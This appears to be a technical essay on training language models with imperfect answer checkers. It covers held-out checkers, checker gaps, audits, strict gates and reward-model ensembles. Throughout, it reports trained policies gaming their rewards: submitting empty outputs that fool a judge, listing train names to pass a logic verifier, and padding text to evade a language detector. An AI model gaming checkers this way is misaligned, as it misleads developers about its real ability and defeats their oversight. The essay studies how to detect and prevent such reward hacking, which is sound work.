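The algebra is right, and it refutes any general claim that holding a test out gives better models. But the reply supports the possible rise in the base rate only with hypothetical cases, not measurements. The rise is easier to believe for answer checkers, because an exact comparison stops rewarding 12346, so a policy that had been rounding carelessly now gets more reward by being careful. The selection argument is therefore weaker for a precise mathematical checker than for the misalignment tests it was designed for.

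The argument about information still holds despite the reply. If a developer trained on the test, nearly every model could pass whether training had raised the share of good models to 60% or left it at 10%. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a measurement that wasn't used in training.

### What a gap between two checkers measures

To see which mistakes make up the checker gap, let $a$ be the share of all responses that a checker wrongly accepts and $b$ the share that it wrongly rejects. Its acceptance rate is then the share of correct responses plus $a$ minus $b$. Subtracting the held-out checker's rate ($H$) from the training checker's ($T$) cancels the share of correct responses and leaves

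$$\text{gap} = (a_T - a_H) + (b_H - b_T)$$

Developers track the gap to detect changes in the first bracket, which compares the wrong answers that the two checkers accept. A change in the second bracket, which compares the correct answers they reject, can hide a change in the first or be mistaken for one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports figures that show how the gap between two checkers can understate wrong acceptances. On 500 problems answered by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. If the language model were the training checker and the rule-based checker were held out, the language model would accept 139 more answers, or 27.8% of the total. It wrongly accepted 33.6%, but the gap is smaller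 because it also rejected more correct answers than the rule-based checker did.

A single value of the gap is therefore hard to interpret, and how it changes during training is more informative. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of that change, though it uses rubrics instead of answer keys. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a *rubric*, a list of things a good response should contain, and a language model judged which of them the response satisfied. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but their grades never affected the reward.

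Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend.

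These percentages cover only new credits, so they are probably higher than the share of all credits that were wrong. A judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it for the first time even though the response is no better. Once a policy stops improving, these accidental credits make up more of the new ones, so the share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge. But they don't explain why the weak judge's total reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground truth, and they ran each configuration only once, although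 two larger policies trained on the medical questions with the weak judge showed a similar rise.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that didn't require the panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave those responses with and without the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' propositions, which rule out guarantees but not success on a particular task, and a rubric contains a good deal of knowledge about the task. The result suggests that a second checker isn't always the only practical source of warning, but Mahmoud and colleagues still needed the panel to show that the measure worked.

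The panel also missed some flaws because it used the same rubrics as the training judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they graded without it. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Sharing an answer key between checkers creates the same kind of problem.

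### A large gap without measurable damage

A gap can also be wide from the start and do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in programming, where a checker runs the policy's code on a set of tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. One group of runs used the MBPP benchmark's original tests for reward, about three per task, and the other used a later collection of about 105 extra tests per task. Both trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, with five random seeds and 400 steps per run.

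The runs with the weaker tests received 8.37 percentage points more training reward. On tasks outside the training set, their policies scored only 0.20 points lower than the policies trained with the extra tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Both groups were graded with the extra tests, which if anything should have favoured the policies trained with them. Most of the 8.37 points therefore reflects how lenient the weaker tests were, not a difference in programming ability.

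The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow from its level at the start of training. Untrained models already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded errors the model already made, and finds no sign that it learned to exploit the tests. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected. The result applies to small models and short programs.

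Zhang's false positives differ from one task to the next, because each depends on how a wrong program gets past that task's weak tests. If a group of responses contains both wrong and correct programs that pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not directly favour the wrong ones. The weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs made the same kinds of error across prompts. For example, it often gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, so a policy could learn one way of writing that earned undeserved credit on many questions. This difference may explain why the errors grew in Mahmoud and colleagues' study but not in Zhang's.

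Developers should first measure the gap between the two checkers' scores on the untrained policy, because a gap that exists before training cannot be a result of optimization. A gap that grows during training is more concerning, especially if the responses the checkers disagree on share the same feature across many different problems. In Huang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o, the gap grew before accuracy collapsed. Even a stable gap means that some wrong answers may be earning reward, in which case the training reward overstates what the policy can do.

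### When the stricter checker is wrong

One objection to holding out the stricter checker is that the gap between the two checkers may consist mostly of correct answers that the stricter one fails to recognize. Stricter checkers often miss correct answers. In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark on learning to solve olympiad problems from textbooks, a rule-based checker accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B. A language model then accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 that the rules had rejected. A developer who trained on both checkers combined and held out the rules alone would see a gap of 26 percentage points. If the language model's verdicts were right, that entire gap would consist of correct answers that the rules had rejected. *StudyBench* instead uses the rules as the reward, because they rarely accept a wrong answer, and reserves the language model for evaluation.

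False negatives can also widen the gap. In Xin's audit, the default setting of one widely used library rejected 37.2% of correct answers that differed from the reference only in spacing or punctuation. If a policy gradually starts putting a full stop inside the answer box, a held-out checker with that setting will reject more of its answers, though they are as correct as before. Another checker in the audit returned no verdict on 12.7% of harmless rewrites, and a monitor that counts missing verdicts as rejections would add those to the gap too. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that works without a reference answer and that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If a policy learned to solve more hard problems, a held-out checker like this would reject many of the new correct answers, and the gap would grow.

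Holding the stricter checker out of the reward partly answers this objection, because its false negatives then don't withhold credit from correct responses during training. The reward model that Gupta and Joshi describe accepts very few wrong responses but rejects almost two fifths of the correct ones, so it would be a poor way to decide which responses earn reward. It could still be useful as a monitor, provided the developer checks a sample of the responses it rejects.

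An illustrative example shows how such a check works. Suppose the training checker accepts 66% of responses and the held-out checker 60%, so the gap is 6 points. Assume for simplicity that the held-out checker accepts nothing that the training checker rejects. The developer draws 100 of the disputed responses at random and has a person judge them. Of these, 70 turn out to be correct answers that the held-out checker wrongly rejected, and 30 are real errors. The estimated share of accepted errors among all responses is then

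$$6 \text{ points} \times \frac{30}{100} = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.4 points. At this rate of disagreement, the developer has to score about 1,700 responses to find 100 disputed ones, but a person reads only those 100.

If the checkers disagree in both directions, the estimate should be based on the share of responses that only the training checker accepts, not on the gap. Suppose the gap is 6 points and the held-out checker alone accepts 2% of responses. The training checker alone then accepts 8%, and if 30% of those are errors, the estimate is 2.4 points. Developers should therefore record each kind of disagreement as well as the gap.

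Audits are also more informative when developers repeat them. Suppose that early in the same run the gap was 5.5 points and 8 of 100 disputed responses were errors, so accepted errors made up about 0.4% of responses. When the gap reaches 6 points, that share is 1.8%, more than four times as high, although the gap has grown by only half a point.

Judging the disputed responses can be difficult. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests in the main experiment. Under the first set of written rules, 68.8% counted as genuinely wrong. That figure fell to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as the audit uncovered more defects in the extra tests and other causes unrelated to the model. Counting every failure as an error would have roughly doubled the true number. Most final answers in mathematics are easier to judge than programs, but disputes over rounding, units or an ambiguous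 question need similar written rules.

An audit of disagreements cannot find errors that both checkers accept. The developer has to look for those by sampling responses that both accept, and a small sample can easily miss them. If the two checkers jointly accept 60% of responses and an audit of 100 of these finds no error, the true error rate among them could still be about 3%. Those errors would make up another 1.8% of all responses, as many as the audit of the disputed responses found.

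## The case for putting the stricter checker into the reward

A held-out checker can show that a policy is exploiting the training checker, but it doesn't stop the exploitation. While the gap between the two checkers' scores widens, every update keeps rewarding the wrong answers that cause it. To fix this, the developer has to stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward, and the obvious change is to add the stricter checker. On this view, holding the stricter checker out only delays adding it to the reward, while the exploitation damages the run.

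Runs that used a better checker as the reward support this approach. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when the one trained with the weak judge had passed its peak. Gupta and Joshi cite a more direct test, the experiment in which 5 of 10 runs on MATH problems collapsed. In most of the collapses, the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit empty outputs that a language-model judge accepted. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on the outputs that had fooled it. The mean number of false positives over ten runs fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A fresh search still found outputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so the repair left other loopholes open.

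### When accepted errors multiply

Delay costs more if rewarded errors make further errors more likely. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which this happens. They divide responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). The policy's acceptance probability is $p$, and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are errors, so $p_H = pq$ and $p_G = p(1-q)$. For each group $S$, the vector $\bar{s}_S$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. It points in the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that probability fastest. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, $q$ grows exactly when

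$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^\top(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

This is their Proposition 3.2. The first term, leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. For example, learning to estimate might make 12345 more likely than 617 but make 12346 more likely still. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It is proportional to $q$ because errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. If the vectors stay the same, training therefore pushes harder towards errors as that share grows.

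In the simplest case, a prompt has one response of each kind, and each response has its own parameter. The logarithm of the ratio $p_H/p_G$ then changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$. If the correct response has probability $p_H = 0.3$ and the accepted error has probability $p_G = 0.1$, the error becomes less likely relative to the correct response, but if the two probabilities are swapped, it becomes more likely.

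Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a simplified problem in which the policy picks one response to each prompt from a fixed list. In the main setting, two thirds of responses passed at the start. The first term began at −1 and the second at $4q$, so the share of errors would start to grow only if it began above 25%. When the share began at 10%, correctness and reward rose together. When it began at 30%, correctness rose at first because acceptance was growing quickly, then fell while the reward kept rising. When it began at 50%, correctness fell throughout. A developer who added a better checker while the share was still low would have avoided most of this decline.

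The condition describes one moment of training, and the vectors change as the policy does, so it doesn't show that delay always makes the problem grow. When the researchers kept the initial share at 30% but changed the features of the rejected responses so that the first term began at −3, correctness rose throughout the period they plotted. Zhang found no growth in real programming runs either, and in one of the three model families the share of false positives fell slightly. But calculating the two terms requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong, so a developer can't tell from the training record which case applies.

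### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues' own remedy feeds the results of audits into training. If $p_A$ is the probability of the errors that audits have found, and $g_R$ is the gradient of the expected reward, the parameters $\theta$ follow

$$\dot{\theta} = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_A, \qquad P_\perp = I - \frac{g_R\, g_R^\top}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}$$

Subtracting $\nabla p_A$ makes the audited errors less likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The subtraction alone could also make correct responses less likely, because they depend on the same parameters. The projection $P_\perp$ therefore removes the part of the correction along the reward gradient. Acceptance then rises as fast as it would without the correction, at least for that instant, and any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

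Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which this works. Audits must cover every accepted error that the policy produces, their labels must be exact, and the training checker must have no false negatives. Suppose the correction also keeps a minimum strength $\kappa$ relative to the share of errors, and $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors from the reward. With $m = D/(4\lambda\kappa)$, the share of errors at time $t$ is limited by

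$$q(t) \le m + \bigl(q(0) - m\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}$$

The initial share of errors decays exponentially, but continuing pressure from the reward can leave a remainder of up to $m$, which shrinks as the correction gets stronger. Partial audits can also work if the audited errors are similar enough to the others that suppressing them suppresses the rest. In the bandit, the final probability of an error fell as the audited fraction rose.

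The language-model experiment used the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which the checker tested only the last two digits. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training method | Accepted responses audited | Correct responses | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
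| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | One in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | One in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing one accepted response in four took an average of 72 audits per run, against 293 for full auditing, and kept nearly all the benefit. The projection did not improve the final result, but training reached it sooner. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

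The version without projection is close to adding a perfect second checker to the reward. Since $g_R$ is the gradient of $p_G + p_H$, subtracting the gradient of $p_H$ leaves the gradient of $p_G$, which training would follow if wrong answers that the first checker accepts earned no reward. A larger $\lambda$ amounts to giving those answers a negative reward. The experiment therefore supports adding the second checker to the reward when its judgments are exact. If a real checker supplied the labels, the correction would also push the policy away from correct answers that this checker wrongly rejects, and would do nothing about wrong answers that it accepts.

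The same figures show why switching to an exact checker is harder later in training. If the developer switched before reinforcement learning, about 95% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one correct answer to reinforce. After 20 rounds of GRPO alone, only about 16% would. Both percentages assume that every problem has the average success rate. The developer could avoid this by returning to an early checkpoint, but would lose the training done since then.

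A compute-intensive checker need not score every training step. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into a checker for arithmetic problems, then replaced it with a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the behavior that triggered the faulty checker's errors and combined it with correct reasoning. Occasional use of a better checker can restore correctness while leaving the policy able to fool the weaker one.

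### Closing one loophole in logic problems

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, compared two rewards on the same task. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The simpler checker applies the proposed rule to the given trains and tests whether it produces the right labels. A policy can pass without finding a real rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. The stricter checker first renames every train and car but keeps colours and other attributes the same, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

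The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. When the simpler checker supplied the reward, the two checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. The simpler checker's score then kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by step 500 the gap had reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

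This is good evidence that the stricter reward removed the incentive to list names. But the gap in the second run compares the simpler checker with the one used in training, so it can't show whether the policy exploited the training checker. For instance, a policy could describe each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". Renaming the trains wouldn't change these attributes, so both checkers would accept the rule. Testing the rule on new trains could expose this, but Helff and colleagues don't report such a test for the trained policies. They also leave open whether their findings carry over to mathematics.

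Their survey of existing models also suggests that longer training can lead a model to use a loophole that it would not use after a shorter run. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters never used the shortcut in 1,000 problems. Olmo 3.1, which was trained for longer with reinforcement learning under the same setup, used it 13 times. This is a small number, but a developer who judged the simpler checker by the earlier model would have seen no reason to replace it.

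### What a gate costs

The stricter checker in Helff and colleagues' experiment closes a known loophole without rejecting genuine rules. Answer checkers in mathematics can seldom be made stricter without rejecting some correct answers. Suppose a lenient checker accepts 98% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, while a strict checker accepts 86% and 1%. These figures are illustrative, though 86% is the average recall that Huang and colleagues report for rule-based checkers. If the two checkers' errors are independent, a gate that requires both to accept will pass $0.98 \times 0.86 = 0.843$ of correct responses and $0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, half of them correct, the lenient checker rewards an average of 490 correct responses and 50 wrong ones, while the gate rewards 421 correct responses and 0.5 wrong ones.

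The independence assumption matters mainly for wrong answers. The gate accepts between 84% and 86% of correct responses however the checkers' errors overlap, but its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%. It reaches 1%, ten times the rate under independence, if the lenient checker accepts every wrong answer that the strict one does. Checkers that share an answer key or parsing code are likely to share some mistakes.

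Youden's $J$, the measure of overall accuracy that Gupta and Joshi use, is 0.88 for the lenient checker and 0.84 for the gate, so the gate scores slightly worse even though it removes 99% of the rewarded errors.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why $J$ matters when errors are random. They assume that the checker reverses a fixed fraction of its verdicts on correct responses, and another on wrong ones, whatever the response contains. On average, a correct response then earns the true-positive rate and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate, so being correct is worth $J$. GRPO divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the difference in advantage $J/\sigma$. If $w$ is the probability of a wrong response and $\eta$ sets the learning rate, then

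$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Wrong responses disappear over training if $J$ is positive, come to dominate if it is negative, and show no trend if it is zero. As long as $J$ stays positive, random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not the final result.

The standard deviation complicates the comparison between the two checkers, because it depends on how many responses pass. Putting the illustrative rates into $J/\sigma$ gives:

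| Wrong responses | Lenient checker | Gate | Change in learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 3.02 | +34% |
| 50% | 1.77 | 1.70 | −3% |
| 10% | 2.84 | 1.97 | −31% |

The gate speeds up learning on hard problems, where false positives would otherwise make up almost half of the rewarded responses. On problems that the policy mostly solves, it slows learning by rejecting correct answers. This slowdown grows towards the end of training. By Rad and colleagues' formula for that stage, the gate needs about 2.7 times as many steps as the lenient checker to reduce wrong responses to the same low level. If the advantage is not divided by $\sigma$, as in Dr. GRPO, the difference in advantage is $J$, and the gate is about 4% slower at every level of difficulty.

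Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly reversing the checker's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with a perfect checker, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$, 13.4% at $J = 0$ and 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. At $J = 0.3$, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

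The standard deviation explains this difference better than the rates of improvement late in training, which the paper links it to. Those rates favour a checker with no false negatives, but that checker did worse. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the formula for $J/\sigma$ predicts that early learning is more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. The models were still solving few problems when training ended, so the early stage probably mattered more. This favours a strict reward on hard problems even if no policy ever exploits an error.

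### What $J$ leaves out

Exploitable errors strengthen the case for the gate, but $J$ doesn't account for this because it treats the error rates as fixed. Suppose the lenient checker's 10% false-positive rate comes from a single feature that appears in one wrong response in ten and always gets the response accepted. If the policy learns to include that feature every time, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and $J$ falls from 0.88 to −0.02. If the strict checker rejects wrong responses with this feature as reliably as other wrong responses, the gate's $J$ falls only to about 0.83. The gate therefore goes from 0.04 below the lenient checker to about 0.85 above it.

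Egashira and colleagues make the same objection to $J$ based on their arithmetic runs, where systematic errors could ruin training even when rare at first. Gupta and Joshi note that developers find conflicting advice in the literature, either to maximize $J$ or to put precision first. The conflict mostly disappears once the kind of error is clear. $J$ is a reasonable guide for errors the policy can't influence, but precision deserves more weight if a false positive has a trigger the policy can learn. Gupta and Joshi also point out that Rad and colleagues' analysis has no counterpart for exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues' growth condition covers such errors, but it assumes exact gradients of the expected reward and leaves out GRPO's normalization.

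### What rejected correct answers teach the policy

Most of a strict checker's false negatives depend on the form of the answer, and a policy can learn to avoid the forms that fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives an example in which the reference answer was 448/15625 and an exact-match rule rejected 0.028672, the same number as a decimal. A policy trained with this rule would learn to leave fractions as fractions. This is harmless if the policy already writes fractions some of the time and users don't mind reading them.

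Egashira and colleagues tested how far this adaptation can go. They first made the checker reject correct answers that contained a common typesetting marker. The policies stopped using the marker, then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. Accuracy still improved, but the improvement took longer to begin. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese, while the OLMo policy inserted repeated English words that kept the detector from classifying its responses as English. Both policies got better at arithmetic, but neither learned to answer in a way that an English-speaking user would want. The OLMo policy also learned to get around the detector to receive credit for correct answers, so false negatives can encourage manipulation too.

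A policy can adapt only if the checker accepts some correct answers, so a checker that rejected every correct answer in a subject would stop progress there. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version early in their runs, when PRIME marked every response wrong on many problems for which larger models found at least one correct response. The harm can also last to the end of training. On general science questions, where the rules recognized only 47% of correct answers, Huang and colleagues' fallback raised the final score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.3 points in mathematics.

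Strictness can also make errors in the answer key more harmful. If the key gives 8/3 as 2.66, a checker with a 1% tolerance accepts both 2.66 and the correctly rounded 2.67. An exact comparison accepts only 2.66 and rewards the policy for rounding wrongly. One such error has little effect, but if the key always truncates instead of rounding, the policy would learn to do the same.

Developers can recover some of the signal lost when a strict checker rejects correct answers, without loosening the checker on every response. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction from the noisy-rewards paper that needs only the false-negative rate. The developer sends about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small language model, uses its verdicts to estimate how many were correct, and adjusts the gradient to compensate. In a test with false negatives that depended on format, the run scored 31.2 with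 the correction and 20.4 without it. The method depends on the small model's accuracy, and no paper in Gupta and Joshi's survey, including the noisy-rewards paper, tests it against exploitable false positives.

Before adding a strict checker to the reward, a developer can measure whether its false negatives are spread across all problems or concentrated in some of them. The overall rejection rate doesn't distinguish these cases. If the checker rejects 14% of correct answers to every problem, the policy still has plenty to learn from, but if it rejects every correct answer to 14% of problems, those problems are lost from training. The developer can sample several responses to each problem, audit the rejected ones, and count the problems that have correct responses but no accepted ones.

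## The case for ensembles and a reserved checker

A developer with three or more checkers can train on several of them and keep at least one out of the reward. Training on several makes exploitation harder, because a wrong answer that passes one checker may fail another. The reserved checker can then help detect wrong answers that still earn reward. This works only if the checkers make different mistakes. If they all accept the same wrong answers, adding checkers to the reward doesn't make exploitation harder, and the reserved checker won't detect those answers.

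Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is the output of a *reward model*, a language model trained on people's preferences to score each response. An *ensemble* is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines.

### Reward-model ensembles

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimizes an imperfect reward model. To avoid paying people to judge every response, they replaced human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained much smaller *proxy* reward models on 90,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimized a policy against a proxy while the gold model scored the same responses. The gold model was in effect a held-out checker whose scores were correct by definition.

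They optimized the policy by reinforcement learning and also by *best-of-n* selection, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

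where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Best-of-n therefore does best at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and reinforcement learning at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

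Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced the single proxy with five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. If the $k$ members give response $a$ to prompt $q$ the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the three rules they compared are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(q,a), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i(q,a)$$

$$R_{\text{uncertainty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \bigl(R_i(q,a) - R_{\text{mean}}\bigr)^2$$

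If one member badly overrates a response, the mean score rises, but the minimum rises only if every other member overrates it too. The uncertainty-weighted rule penalizes disagreement by subtracting the variance of the scores, scaled by $\lambda$.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples. The gold score never declined under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but it declined under the mean when they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Compared with a single proxy, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without the flipped labels and 75% with them.

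Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. The two conservative rules reduced the decline in gold score, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), which did not notably reduce performance. With a single proxy, eliminating the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty works like early stopping, so the ensemble probably postponed the decline rather than removing its cause.

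Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the largest ensemble with different pretraining seeds had a win rate of 90% against the unoptimized policy, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

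Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all their members shared an error. A policy trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was rewarded for factual consistency. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so no rule for combining their scores could have penalized them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, so their scores agree even when they are wrong.

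Coste and colleagues' design would miss errors of this kind if the gold model shared them. If the gold model overrates lists, for example, a policy that writes more lists will appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a related effect with two evaluators that they kept out of training. One had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble, and the other, Google's PaLM 2, had not. They found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2. A reserved checker that shares training data with the reward can therefore make a run look better than it is.

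Much later work has reduced the memory and computation that ensembles need. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three small output layers on one shared model and used the lowest of their scores as the reward. This gave gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models, with less memory and training time. But the separate models all started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison leaves out diversity in pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save resources, including adding small trainable adapters to a shared model and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one.

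### Combining yes-or-no verdicts

The same rules apply to answer checkers, whose scores are only 0 or 1. If $m$ of $k$ checkers accept a response, the minimum is 1 only when all of them accept, which is a gate. The maximum is 1 when any of them accepts, as with a fallback. The median of an odd number of verdicts is a majority vote. The uncertainty-weighted rule becomes

$$\frac{m}{k} - \lambda\,\frac{m}{k}\Bigl(1 - \frac{m}{k}\Bigr)$$

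With two checkers and $\lambda = 2$, a disputed answer earns nothing, so the rule acts as a gate. With a smaller $\lambda$, a disputed answer earns a reduced reward. On problems where the policy finds no correct answer, this protects as little as a plain average does.

The next table compares the rules for three checkers that each accept 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. These rates are illustrative. The last column keeps the 5% rate for each checker but assumes that 2% of wrong responses pass all three, which makes the correlation between any two checkers' false positives about 0.39.

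| Rule | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted, independent errors | Wrong responses accepted, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must accept | 72.9% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Majority | 97.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Any may accept | 99.9% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

If errors are independent, requiring all three checkers to accept removes almost every false positive. If errors are shared, it removes barely more of them than a majority vote does and still rejects 27% of correct responses. A majority vote is therefore preferable when the policy can't influence the errors. But if the policy can learn a trigger that works on two of the checkers but not the third, a majority vote will reward it every time, while requiring all three to accept will not.

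When any one checker can accept an answer, the policy only has to exploit the weakest checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested checkers that accept too much, using executable policy rules for which a program can compute the exact reward. In every replication run, training on one such checker gave a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and a differently built checker lowered it further. The experiment used single checkers, with no fallback.

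### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language-model judges share their errors. If $r$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $n$ judges carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Nine frontier models from seven families judged which of two responses was better in RewardBench, a benchmark with known answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the effective number of votes was $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.44) = 1.99$. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the effective number 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise these numbers above $1/r$, which is about 2.3 and 2.6.

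On the sentence questions, the nine judges all agreed in 319 of 1,000 cases and were wrong in 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the three most highly correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

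In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.56, among recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although each was right on 91% to 93% of cases. The average correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three most accurate models alone.

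Independence may matter more for a reserved checker than for checkers that vote. A reserved checker is meant to reject wrong answers that the training checkers accept, so a moderately accurate checker with different errors can be more useful than another frontier model. The less accurate checker will also reject more correct answers, and the developer will have to audit more disagreements.

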